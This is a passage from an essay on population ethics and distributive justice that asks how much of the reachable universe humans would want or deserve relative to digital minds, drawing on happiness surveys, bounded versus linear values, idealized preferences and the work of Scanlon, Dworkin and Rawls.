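Even if more money goes with more happiness, the effect is small, and that is probably the main reason most people chose $10 million when they could have had $100 billion. Killingsworth and colleagues put the difference in median happiness between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points on a 100-point scale. That is a 17-fold difference in income, so each tenfold increase brings about four points. At that rate, an extra $50,000 a year adds a little over one point for someone who earns $50,000, but less than a hundredth of a point for someone who earns $10 million.

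A small drawback can outweigh a tiny benefit. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income affected happiness less than a third as much as a headache did. Three fourfold increases make a 64-fold increase, so if the logarithmic pattern holds for large fortunes, 64 times as much money would not make up for a lasting worry as bad as a headache. A person who expects a huge fortune to bring kidnappers, lawsuits or quarrels with her children could sensibly prefer $10 million to $640 million. She might also have named a sum that felt like plenty, without asking whether more would be slightly better.

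So people can have logarithmic wants and still name modest sums, which means a modest answer doesn't prove that someone's wants have a limit. Under C or A, machines could presumably deal with the kidnappers and lawsuits, and then the small gains from further wealth would matter again.

The logarithmic pattern also can't continue indefinitely on a scale that ends at 100. At four points for each tenfold increase, the hundred-million-fold increase under C would add about 33 points, and the trillionfold increase under A about 49. Someone who now rates her happiness at 60 would reach 93 under C and 109 under A, which is impossible. If her happiness followed the pattern up to 100 and then stopped rising, C would give her 33 of the 40 points she could gain, or a little over 80%. This is guesswork, since the data stop about six orders of magnitude short of C, but on this basis Shulman and Bostrom's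 estimate of 90% seems reasonable for ordinary happiness.

All these studies also compare richer people with poorer ones, so they may be measuring the effect of being richer than others. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes Easterlin's observation that Americans' average life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend while their country grew much richer. Social comparison is one explanation, because a person whose neighbours get rich at the same time is no better off relative to them. Adaptation is another. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* describes the theory that people get used to higher incomes and come to expect and desire more. If either explanation accounts for most of Easterlin's observation, great wealth for everyone would bring less happiness than the comparisons suggest, under A as well as under C, and humans would again have little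 to gain from the larger share.

### Aims that reach beyond one's own life

Bain and Bongiorno asked people about their own ideal lives, and the happiness researchers asked people how they felt. Neither question would reveal the aims that the objection to C relies on. A missionary might need only $20,000 a year for her ideal life and be happy on it, while hoping that her church will reach every inhabited world. A man who chose $10 million might also think that a galaxy full of human families would be far better than an empty one.

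The best evidence about concern for future lives in general comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total welfare, as the total view does, but also populations with higher average welfare. Some cared so much about the average that they thought adding suffering people would improve a miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else. Prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

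Someone can think it good to create a happy person without having a linear aim. A linear aim requires that the trillionth happy life add as much value as the first, and someone who thinks it good to create a happy person may also be unwilling to give up anything for more lives. Earlier surveys by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, give a rough upper bound on how many people hold the total view. Spears asked people to rank populations of either "10 billion" or "many more" people. When everyone in both populations had an excellent life, only 46% ranked the larger one higher. Anyone who holds the total view has to rank it higher, so at most 46% of these respondents held that view consistently. The true figure is probably far lower, since people who think that extra lives matter less and less would also have preferred the larger population.

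There is also some reason to doubt how firm these opinions are. According to *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the work of Caviola and colleagues, expects people's answers to depend on which populations they are choosing between. He has only weak confidence in the finding that creating a happy person seems as good as creating an unhappy one seems bad. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that when researchers asked what mix of lives would justify pressing a button to create a new world, people on average wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, so it has a stake in this result. But people who mean it would welcome expansion only if about 99% of the settlers would be happy, and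 they would want a guarantee of that more than a larger share of the stars.

Few surveys cover expansion itself. *The long term future an attitude survey* gave 403 college-educated Americans a passage arguing that a bigger population is better, other things being equal, and that humanity should eventually spread beyond the solar system. The hope that humanity will spread to other solar systems won more support than the preference for a population of ten billion over one billion. The survey is a poor guide to public opinion because respondents had just read an argument for both views, and many seem to have misunderstood the question about population size. Still, it suggests that some people want humanity to reach the stars without wanting a great many people there. They may care about exploration or survival, and a small share of resources serves both well.

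Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled the race to colonize space, asked people more generally what they most try to promote or grow through their actions. His 24 informal polls for *Who Cares About The Future?* collected 2,932 responses. Deep values came second, intellectual opinions third and moral norms fifth, while family came eighth, nation tenth and DNA eleventh. Hanson's readers are an unusual group, so I would not put weight on the exact order. But if other people are at all like them, more people hope to pass on ideas than genes, which fits how few people want very large families. Ideas take few resources to copy, and someone with this aim most needs other minds to listen.

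### How a faint aim takes over

Even if the surveys are right that hardly anyone today cares much about a linear aim, that may not be true when people are vastly richer. As William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Convergence and Compromise*, returns usually diminish quickly for wants for oneself, but more slowly or not at all for the wish to do good in the world. As people grow richer, each extra unit of resources adds less to their own comfort, until even someone with a weak wish to do good would rather spend the next unit on that.

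A simple formula makes the point precise. Let a woman's wealth *w* be split between her own consumption *c* and spending *g* on a linear aim, with both measured in multiples of what an average person has today. Let the value to her be

*v* = ln(*c*) + *a* × *g*,

where *a* is how much she cares about the aim. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/*c* of value, and one more unit spent on the aim adds *a*. She spends everything on herself while 1/*c* is greater than *a*. Once her consumption reaches 1/*a*, the two are equal, and from then on every further unit goes to the aim.

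If *a* is one in a million, she gives nothing to the aim until she consumes a million times as much as an average person does now, so no survey of her habits would reveal this aim. The table uses the same trillionfold growth as before, so she has 10⁸ under C and 10¹² under A.

| *a* | Share of wealth she spends on the aim under C | Share under A | C's gain over today as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
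| One in a million | 99% | 99.9999% | 0.011% |
| One in a billion | 0% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| One in a hundred billion | 0% | 90% | 54% |
| One in a trillion | 0% | 0% | 67% |

In the second row, where *a* is one in a billion, the woman would spend nothing on her linear aim even under C, with a hundred million times today's wealth. She would look like a contented consumer for her whole life, yet by her own values C would have given her less than 2% of what A would have. C would give her half as much as A only if *a* were as low as about one in a hundred billion.

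It is reasonable to doubt that anyone's values stay linear over twelve orders of magnitude, or that an aim this weak should determine any choice. The formula also assumes that the aim depends on her own spending. If she wants happy lives to exist, whoever creates them, and digital minds are already creating them, she loses much less.

Evidence that people have modest personal wants makes the problem worse. If her own consumption is satiable, with value 1 − 1/*c* in place of ln(*c*), she switches to the aim when her consumption reaches 1/√*a*. With *a* at one in a million, that happens at a thousand times today's average. With the logarithm, she would switch only at a million times the average. So the people who told Bain and Bongiorno that $10 million would be plenty would be the soonest to switch to a linear aim, if they have one. C suits them almost perfectly if they don't.

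### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires are the nearest thing to a test, because spending more on themselves no longer makes much difference to them. Forethought estimates that they give away 6% of the $800 billion a year that their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that richer people do not give away a noticeably larger share than poorer people, and in rich countries they may give a smaller one. They take this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth would not raise the share that goes to altruistic ends.

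The formula implies that a low rate of giving sets only a loose upper limit on *a*. The world has about 3,000 billionaires, and their average notional income is some $270 million a year, or about 19,000 times what an average person earns. If a billionaire with that income gives nothing to a linear aim, his *a* is below one in 19,000. It could still be one in a million or one in a billion, and in either case C would give him less than 2% of what A would.

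The 6% is also an average over people who may have very different aims. Under the formula, two people with equal fortunes but different values of *a* could behave quite differently, one giving nothing and the other nearly everything, so the average could come from a few people with strong linear aims and many with none. Some giving has nothing to do with linear aims. For example, a donor who wants his name on a museum is satisfied when the museum opens. Billionaires leave most of the other 94% invested rather than consuming it, and some of them may be saving for a linear aim. A founder who keeps his shares in a rocket company because he wants to settle Mars is spending on that aim, even though keeping them doesn't count as giving to charity.

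Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that the aims that take over may not be altruistic. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might collect galaxies just to own them. He might want more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival has, a positional aim that could absorb any amount of resources. Others might follow an ideology they have never examined. A rich society could therefore put most of its resources into aims without a limit even if nobody had become more generous.

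Under C, a generous person who wants there to be happy lives can be glad about what digital minds do with the other 99.99%, but the collector of galaxies can't, because the galaxies he wants would belong to someone else. If selfish linear wants turn out to be common among very rich people, C will disappoint more of them than a survey of population ethics would suggest.

### Counting people or counting wealth

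Even an accurate count of people might be the wrong measure, because some aims lead people to save, which increases their share of wealth over time. Forethought points out that anyone who cares as much about the far future as about the present has a reason to invest now and spend later, while most people prefer to consume sooner. If patient people started with 1% of all wealth and reinvested everything at 3% a year, while everyone else consumed enough that their wealth grew by only 1% a year, the patient people would own half of all wealth after about 235 years. They might be altruists, misers or missionaries, because saving helps with any aim that can wait.

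A small minority with linear aims could therefore come to control most of the human share, or most of the influence over what humans demand in a negotiation with digital minds. But this takes time. If people settle how to divide resources within a few decades, those with patient aims will still own about as much as they do now.

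## Would people keep these aims after full reflection?

Surveys record what people want after a few minutes' thought. A division of the universe could last for billions of years, and the people living under it would have far more time, knowledge and help with their thinking than survey respondents do. If they would drop their aims that require vast resources after reflection, policy C, which reserves 0.01% of resources for humans, would deprive them of little they would still want. But if people who now want little would come to want a great deal, C is worse than it appears from the surveys.

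### What idealized preferences are

A person's idealized preferences are what she would want with full information, clear reasoning and ample time to reflect. In a well-known example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. If he knew, he would want to put it down, and a friend who wanted to help him would go by that preference.

Ideal-adviser theories extend this thought to everything a person wants. The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her to want in her actual circumstances. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so the informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie can want this for him without being thirsty himself. Similarly, an adviser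 who found cathedrals dull might still tell a builder to go on building them, because the builder's life would go better if he did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim at our "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Every living human would count equally as a starting point. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

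That requirement of agreement disadvantages agent-relative aims. Suppose that after reflection a million women each still want their own descendants to fill the galaxy. No two of them want the same outcome, so the AI has no common wish to act on, except perhaps a wish for a fair rule for dividing the stars. An impartial aim, such as filling the galaxy with as many happy lives as possible, could in principle win everyone's support. Coherent extrapolated volition might therefore drop an agent-relative aim even if everyone who holds it would keep it after reflection. To find out whether people would keep their aims, we have to look at each person's idealized preferences separately.

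### Which adviser?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay that Forethought cites, doubts that a person has just one set of idealized preferences. He criticizes the view that a thing is valuable for someone *because* an idealized version of her would value it. On that view, there is no independent truth about her values, so nobody can test a procedure for idealizing her by checking whether it gets the right answer. Some other standard would have to make one procedure better than another, and Carlsmith finds none that does.

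Full information is a less neutral standard than it looks. A woman could know every fact and still not know how to weigh her wish for a large family against her wish to see humans explore. Her values may also depend on the order in which she learns things, such as whether she raises six children before or after studying population ethics. And a mind that held all the facts would hardly resemble hers. Carlsmith imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, which recommends a universe of intricate machinery. It cannot explain the appeal to him, and he asks why he should trust it.

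She could instead use whatever procedure she now prefers. But she may be as torn between procedures as she is between aims, and she may choose badly. She might, for example, decide to reflect only with people who already agree with her. And if a procedure she had always trusted implied that she should stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

Asking which procedure for reflection a person would choose once idealized does not help. The question is circular, because the answer depends on which procedure was used to idealize them. Almost any procedure could also pass this test. A man brainwashed into wanting only paperclips, for example, would look back on the brainwashing as an improvement.

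Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads it may have learned something or been damaged, but afterwards she will be sure that she learned something. Ten years in a monastery or as a trillionaire might also change someone's aims, and the same doubt would apply.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing whom to listen to, including imaginary wiser versions of themselves. He allows that plausible ways of reflecting may agree on a lot. For example, hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to devote the universe to eating bricks. So even if there is no exact answer to whether a woman would keep her aim, we can ask whether it would survive most of the ways of reflecting she might reasonably accept.

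### Do the aims rest on scarcity, rivalry or instinct?

Some people would stop wanting more after only a little reflection. A king may want a second province so that a bad harvest in the first does not starve his people. Once food is secure, his reason for wanting the province is gone. Much of the wish to expand may be like this, since for most of history more land meant more safety.

Rivalry is harder to give up. A woman who campaigns passionately for a cause may drop it if she discovers that she took it up to impress a friend. A founder who discovers that he wants Mars mainly because a competitor wants it may be embarrassed, or he may not mind. Even if he would prefer that everyone stopped racing, he may not want to be the only one who stops.

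A broader case against these aims is a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief or value by explaining where it came from. According to this argument, natural selection favoured ancestors who cared about status and offspring, and would have done so whether or not these were worth caring about. So our caring about them is no sign that they are worth it, and a person who understood this would care less.

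The evolutionary argument applies less well than one might expect to the wish for countless descendants. People evolved a desire for sex, a love of the children they have, and a concern for their standing among neighbours. They did not evolve a general wish to maximize their descendants. If they had, men would compete fiercely to become sperm donors, but few men try to donate. People who openly want thousands of descendants usually appeal to a religion or to a theory about the future of civilization. The argument therefore discredits an ordinary parent's love for two children more than it discredits a plan to have thousands of descendants.

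The same problem applies to every satiable want that makes C attractive. People like warmth, sweet food, company and the safety of their relatives because ancestors who liked those things left more offspring. If an evolved origin discredits a wish for status, it also discredits these wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe somebody buying his partner a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he could no longer justify putting his partner's interests above a stranger's. Few people would consider that a reason not to buy the present.

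Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argued that one value, equal concern for everyone's good, is an exception to the debunking argument. Natural selection would hardly have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children, so they think reason explains this concern better. If they are right, a person who applied the debunking argument consistently would lose her attachment to comfort and kin and keep an impartial aim that is close to linear. A defender of C hoped the argument would lead to the opposite result, although C could still suit this person if digital minds used their share well.

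Whether the argument works depends on whether there are moral truths independent of us. If there are, a value that selection produced regardless of them is suspect, like a reading from a broken thermometer. If there are none, our values can't have failed to match them. The philosopher Sharon Street, whose 2006 paper is the best-known modern statement of the problem, used it to argue against belief in independent moral truths, not to tell people to give up what they value. If she is right that there are no such truths, the origin of an aim matters only to people who care where it came from.

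Each person can test her own aims by asking whether she still wants something once she knows why she wants it. The wish for a warm bath passes easily, and love of one's children nearly always passes. The wish to own more than a rival will often fail, as will an aim that depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a tenth palace will bring lasting joy. But an aim does not fail just because it is large. A woman who understands exactly why she wants humans to live at every star may want it as much as before.

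### Could reflection make people want more?

Reflection might also give more people linear aims. When people are asked to donate, the number they would help tends to have little effect on how much they offer. In a study from the early 1990s, researchers asked separate groups of Americans how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Someone who saw all three questions together would probably want to revise her answers.

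But she could revise them in two ways. She might decide that each bird matters as much as the last, which makes her aim linear. Or she might decide that she had been paying to live in a country that does not leave oil ponds uncovered, in which case she never cared about the number of birds. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for a higher total of welfare. This points towards the first revision, although a short prompt to think carefully falls far short of full reflection.

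Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers would make people much more likely to adopt linear views that give the far future as much weight as the present. Great wealth would push the same way, as an earlier section explained. Their rough guess is that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the time comes to bargain, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If all altruists have linear preferences, about a tenth of humanity would have such preferences. In that case, with one altruist per thousand people, 99 out of 100 people with linear preferences would want something other than the general good. The guess isn't based on data, but it shows that two people who know this subject well expect linear aims to be common among non-altruists.

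A commenter on an essay about superintelligence by the AI researcher Nate Soares was more hopeful, predicting that idealizing his own wishes would give the same ultimate answers as idealizing everyone's. He thought his idealized self would want to take other people's wishes into account, and that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost at once, leaving the rest of the reachable universe for the welfare of other minds.

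This partly supports C, since he expects to need very little for himself. But he expects to want the remaining resources for others, which is an impartial and probably linear aim, so C suits him only if digital minds use those resources well. This is also one man's forecast about himself, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's collector of galaxies would make a different one.

### Betting everything, or hardly caring

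A person who thinks hard about a limitless aim will eventually have to consider which gambles she should take to pursue it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in and around our solar system. Suppose she can choose between a guarantee of that utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the whole reachable universe, and extinction otherwise. Forethought puts the number of stars within reach at about 10²². If her aim is linear, so that value is proportional to the number of stars in good use, the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ × 10²² = 10¹⁷ star systems and the guarantee is worth one. She then has to rate the gamble as far better, even though it would almost certainly end in extinction.

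Physics limits how far this can go. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out that the reachable universe is finite under all the cosmological possibilities they consider. If the largest prize is 10²² stars, a gambler with a linear aim would never give up a guarantee of one good star system for a chance smaller than one in 10²². But they assume that the laws of physics are roughly as we now understand them. If the gambler gives even a tiny probability to laws that allow unlimited prizes, a large enough prize could again lead her to give up the guarantee for a smaller chance than that.

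She could also keep the aim and refuse the bet. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a theory of which prospects are better does not by itself determine what anyone may do, and a person might think it wrong to risk other people's lives on such odds. But her aim would still imply that the gamble is *better*, and many people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with the aim.

The natural repair is to say that value is bounded. Suppose *n* flourishing star systems have a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches a ceiling of 1 as *n* grows. One system is then worth half the maximum, and no gamble with less than a 50% chance of success is better than having one system for certain. The human share under C, about 10¹⁸ stars, would give a person with this aim practically everything she wants.

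The repair has its own drawback. Once a million systems are flourishing, the value is 0.999999, and filling every other star in reach with happy people would add less than a millionth. She would refuse to fill them if doing so carried slightly more than a one-in-a-million risk of losing what already existed. To someone who thinks the people at those other stars matter as much as the rest of us, this is close to not caring about them.

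It is hard to escape both results, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown in a paper that Forethought cites. Start with the certainty of one flourishing world. Offer to reduce the chance of success by a thousandth, to 99.9%, in return for a prize as much larger as the chooser asks for. Then make the same offer again, each time taking off a thousandth of the chance that is left. Each offer looks generous. After about 11,500 of them the chance of success is one in 100,000, and a person who accepted every offer must prefer that long shot to the certainty she began with. To avoid ending there, she has to say at some step that *no* prize, however large, is worth a thousandth of her chance. (She could also deny that preferring B to A and C to B means preferring C to A, but few people want to give that up.)

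Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views help less than they appear to. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the view becomes linear in practice once there are enough other civilizations, as the average view did. To avoid this, the ceiling must apply to the difference our own civilization makes. But then a person can prefer one option even though another is at least as likely to bring the universe as a whole to any given level of value, which is odd if she cares about how good things are.

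They also find an odd result in views that subtract bad from good before applying the ceiling. On these views, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by enough galaxies of happiness, is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive, and a critic can use their own definition to argue against it. They measure the value of a future by the gambles it is worth, so a person who firmly prefers the common-sense utopia to a 0.001% chance of something better is expressing values that are not linear. They reply that bounded views have defects, but they do not show that these defects are worse than preferring near-certain extinction. A reflective person could reasonably accept a few oddities to avoid that preference.

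Their objections also count against only some aims. A theory of the overall good is defective if it ignores what happens in distant civilizations. But a man who wants his people to build something magnificent doesn't have a theory of the overall good. He cares about what his people do, and he can be untroubled by aliens, or by the thought that half the magnificence would come from the first great city. So the objections mainly give impartial aims a reason to be linear, and digital minds may be able to serve those aims under C. The agent-relative aims that C frustrates can stay bounded without much theoretical difficulty, though they don't have to.

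Someone unsure whether value has an upper limit needs a way to combine the possibilities. Forethought gives the example of a person who has equal credence in one linear theory and two bounded ones. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear theory and 0.8 on each bounded one, for an average of about 0.53. She should then choose the utopia over a gamble between extinction and the best feasible future, unless the gamble offers more than about a 53% chance of the best future.

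Under this scoring, discovering that the universe is larger reduces the linear theory's influence on ordinary choices. In the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had supposed. If our reasoner had lived then, her best feasible future would have become a billion times better by the linear theory's standards. She would still have had to score it at 1, so every choice of ordinary size would have counted for a billionth as much as before. It is hard to believe that learning of more galaxies should make her give less weight to the theory on which galaxies matter most. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that unbounded theories should probably count for more than this method allows, at least in choices between futures better than extinction. They also mention a possible objection, which is that unbounded theories have most at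 stake in possible universes larger than ours, so a person who divided influence among theories before knowing which universe she was in might give unbounded theories most of their influence in those universes and very little in ours.

### Would everyone end up in the same place?

If full reflection led humans and digital minds to the same values, it would hardly matter who held the 99.99%. Humans would have their best reason to want a bigger share if reflection led all of them to one set of values and digital minds to another. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either would happen. They say that present agreement between people is poor evidence that they would agree after full reflection, because nobody has reflected for very long. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction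 has taken them far apart.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument considers two cases, one where moral realism is true and one where it is false. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or good regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is true, careful thinkers might discover the same moral truths, as mathematicians do in mathematics. But they expect that most people would find the truth strange, even alien, and that many would not act on it.

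How they would fail to act depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people could protect their present aims by not finding out whether those aims are wrong, much as some of us avoid conversations about how much we should give to charity. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If so, the temple-builders might keep building even if everyone, including them, agreed that a galaxy of temples is a waste.

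The internalist half of this argument works well for what people will do but poorly for their idealized preferences, because a person with full information has by definition not avoided the unwelcome facts. If realism and internalism are both true, full reflection should give everyone at least some motivation to pursue the same good, even if older loyalties sometimes outweigh that motivation. This conclusion does not follow if externalism is true.

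For the case where realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on somebody's attitudes. On the simplest version, an outcome is better from my point of view if I prefer it. Future people would then converge on what is true from my point of view only if they came to share my present preferences. They could not come to share everyone's present preferences at once, because each of us particularly wants not to starve ourselves.

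A more careful subjectivist appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection. People would converge if there were one objectively correct way to reflect. But someone who became a subjectivist because she distrusts objective standards has no obvious reason to accept one for reflection. If each person may choose how to reflect, their conclusions can differ because ethics leaves many details open, including which experiences are best, as an earlier section described. They can also differ because people disagree about how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, which arguments are persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their starting point. Correcting factual errors and contradictions would not remove those differences.

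Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people usually overestimate how plausible it is that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AIs would not agree with them. Shared human nature is too vague to lead eight billion people to exactly the same ideal. Anything strong enough to do that, such as much better arguments for one view, would probably lead other kinds of mind to the same ideal too.

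This weakens a common reason for resisting C, which is that it is safe to leave control with humans. It weakens that reason less for aims that do not need an exact target. Someone who only wants the stars to go to beings who laugh, grieve and tell stories may find that nearly all humans qualify, whatever they conclude about ethics.

MacAskill similarly expects that he would have strong preferences about the whole cosmos if many kinds of mind would converge on the same values, and preferences closer to common sense if almost none would. If others are like him, impartial linear aims will be strongest when digital minds are most likely to share them.

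### Actual aims or idealized ones?

Suppose one woman wants a quiet life and a few grandchildren, but after centuries of reflection would want a galaxy full of worthwhile lives. Another wants a galaxy full of her own descendants, but after reflection would be content with a dozen. C satisfies the first woman's present aims and the aims the second would have after reflection. Whoever designs an arrangement has to decide, for each woman, which of the two sets of aims to serve.

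The case for the idealized version is strongest when the decision is permanent. Reserving a galaxy for the second woman does her no good if she would soon outgrow her wish for it, and the first may bitterly regret having signed away stars that others have since used. But most people would not accept their idealized selves as judges. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the most common attitudes today are to find the whole idea senseless, to assume that reflection would change nothing, or to see the wiser self as an unwelcome stranger. They add that the wiser self might not persuade people by explaining its reasons, just as no one could have persuaded a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy was important.

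There is also a political danger, because if Carlsmith is right that no procedure is privileged, whoever picks the procedure has some power over the result. A negotiator for the digital minds could sincerely recommend a method of reflection that happens to leave humans wanting very little, and a human expansionist could recommend a different one. It seems safer to correct only what a person would recognize as a mistake by standards she already accepts, as the man with the petrol would, and otherwise to serve her current aims while leaving her free to change them.

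Even this rule is hard to apply to a believer who wants his people to build temples on every world they can reach, and who accepts only reflection that stays within his faith. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such people to politicians, who hire advisers to carry out their programme, not to tell them it is fundamentally wrong. The believer might listen to an adviser who knew scripture better, and might even learn that the number of temples does not matter to God, but he would dismiss an adviser free to conclude that there is no God.

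The believer is arguably like the man with petrol in his glass, because he wants to honour God, and no number of temples will do that if there is no God. But the man with the petrol agrees that a chemist can tell him what is in the glass, while the believer does not agree that open-ended reflection can tell him whether God exists. He may regard holding on to his faith against clever arguments as part of what God asks of him. Reducing his people's share because a simulation of him had lost its faith would mean judging him by a test he had refused to take.

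A believer's refusal to reflect without limits does not bind his descendants, and faiths have their own ways of changing. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that ended plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. A people that would never submit to open-ended reflection may still want to use its stars for something quite different in a few centuries. The designers of an arrangement can respect the believer by serving the aims he actually has, but they should not assume that his great-grandchildren will share them.

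## Does wanting more give someone a claim to more?

Respecting a temple-builder's present aims leaves open how many stars he should get. A small share may frustrate him without treating him unjustly. A man whose love is unrequited is frustrated, but the woman he loves does him no injustice. Injustice can also occur without frustration, as when a slave has learned to want nothing better. So even if policy C, which reserves 0.01% of resources for humans, gives some people very little of what they want, it wrongs them only if some principle gives people a claim to more because they want more. Philosophers have argued about such principles for decades, mostly using more modest wants, such as a taste for good wine.

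### Strong wants and urgent ones

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes two standards for comparing what different people stand to gain or lose. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and an objective standard does not. His best-known case is the man, mentioned earlier, who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the strength of a preference determined the strength of a claim, strangers who ought to help him eat would have at least as much reason to help him build, assuming both required the same sacrifice. Hardly anyone believes they would. Scanlon concludes that a claim on strangers depends on what the interest is, not on how much its holder cares about it. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with his monument, but a weaker one than a claim to enough food.

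The temple-builder who wants more than C gives him is in the same position on a larger scale. In the earlier example, wealth grows a trillionfold. If an excellent life took a thousand times what the average person has today, a billionth of the total would provide one for all eight billion people. C reserves 100,000 times that much for humans. Meeting every urgent human claim would therefore take only a small fraction of the human share, so urgency alone would not justify even the 0.01%.

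Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". We can easily call an interest urgent because we already think people have claims to it, and then explain the claims by the urgency. He still offers an explanation, which Cohen (1989) sets out in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*. People can choose to develop certain interests, so those interests might never have arisen. That makes them peripheral from an objective point of view, and justice need not give them urgent attention, even when a particular person did not choose them.

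Religion is the obvious difficulty, because most of us think religious freedom deserves strong protection even though many people have no religion. Scanlon suggests that religion "or something like it" is central to everyone's life. Cohen asks how this other thing must resemble religion. If it only has to matter as much to the person, the standard is strength of preference again, and Cohen cannot find anything in every normal life that is like religion in another relevant way. His objection seems right, but it does not help the temple-builder much, because freedom to worship can be urgent even if not every additional temple is.

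A better reply for the temple-builder is that he only wants permission to use distant stars, which nobody owns yet, and is not asking strangers for aid. Refusing a man money for a monument is different from forbidding him to quarry a mountain that nobody else wants. If the stone would otherwise go unused, his wanting it is a good reason to let him have it. But digital minds could use the stars too, so he needs a rule about fair shares, and he can't justify one just by pointing to how much he wants them.

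### Expensive tastes

*What is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) compares two rules for distributing resources. Equality of welfare requires transfers until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal, and equality of resources applies the same test to their shares of resources. Dworkin imagines a wealthy man dividing his estate among children who include a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes and a prospective politician with expensive ambitions. If the father wants them all to be equally satisfied, he has to leave the playboy extra money because his tastes cost more to satisfy.

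In another of Dworkin's examples, Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for ancient claret and plovers' eggs, and then needs more money than other people to be as satisfied as they are. Under equality of welfare, the others would have to pay for this. Dworkin thinks this would give Louis more than his fair share. He also thinks we can explain why only if we define fair shares without reference to welfare.

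Linear aims make the problem worse. Suppose two people divide some resources, and we score each by how much of her aim she achieves, as a fraction of what she would achieve with everything. One has a linear aim. The other's achievement rises with the square root of her resources, so she too always wants more. If *x* is the share of the person with the linear aim, their scores are equal when

*x* = √(1 − *x*),

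which gives *x* ≈ 0.62. The person with the linear aim gets 62% and the other gets 38%, only because her returns diminish less. If the second person instead had a satiable aim, and there was a trillion times an average person's present wealth to divide, the same rule would leave her a millionth of it. That is easier to accept, since with a millionth she would already have nearly everything she could want.

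Dworkin prefers to give everyone equal purchasing power and auction the resources until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than her own. The temple-builder would then pay for each star what it was worth to other bidders. He could buy a great many if few others wanted them, but he would not get a larger budget for being more ambitious. If digital minds took part as equals and there were about 80 trillion minds in all, humans as a group would have 0.01% of the purchasing power. C would give humans less than an equal share per head if there were fewer minds than that, and more than an equal share if there were more.

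John Rawls reached a similar conclusion in a 1982 essay, "Social Unity and Primary Goods". He compared a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought justice concerns each citizen's share of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever a person's aims. Citizens help to form their own aims and can adjust them to what they can expect to have. Compensating the second person for his tastes would treat him as a passive carrier of desires, so he should manage as best he can on a fair share.

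A linear aim is unusually easy to adjust in this way. To a person who values each temple equally, ninety temples are nine-tenths as good as a hundred, so he can make full use of whatever share he gets. Someone who needs a hundred stars for one indivisible project may achieve nothing with ninety.

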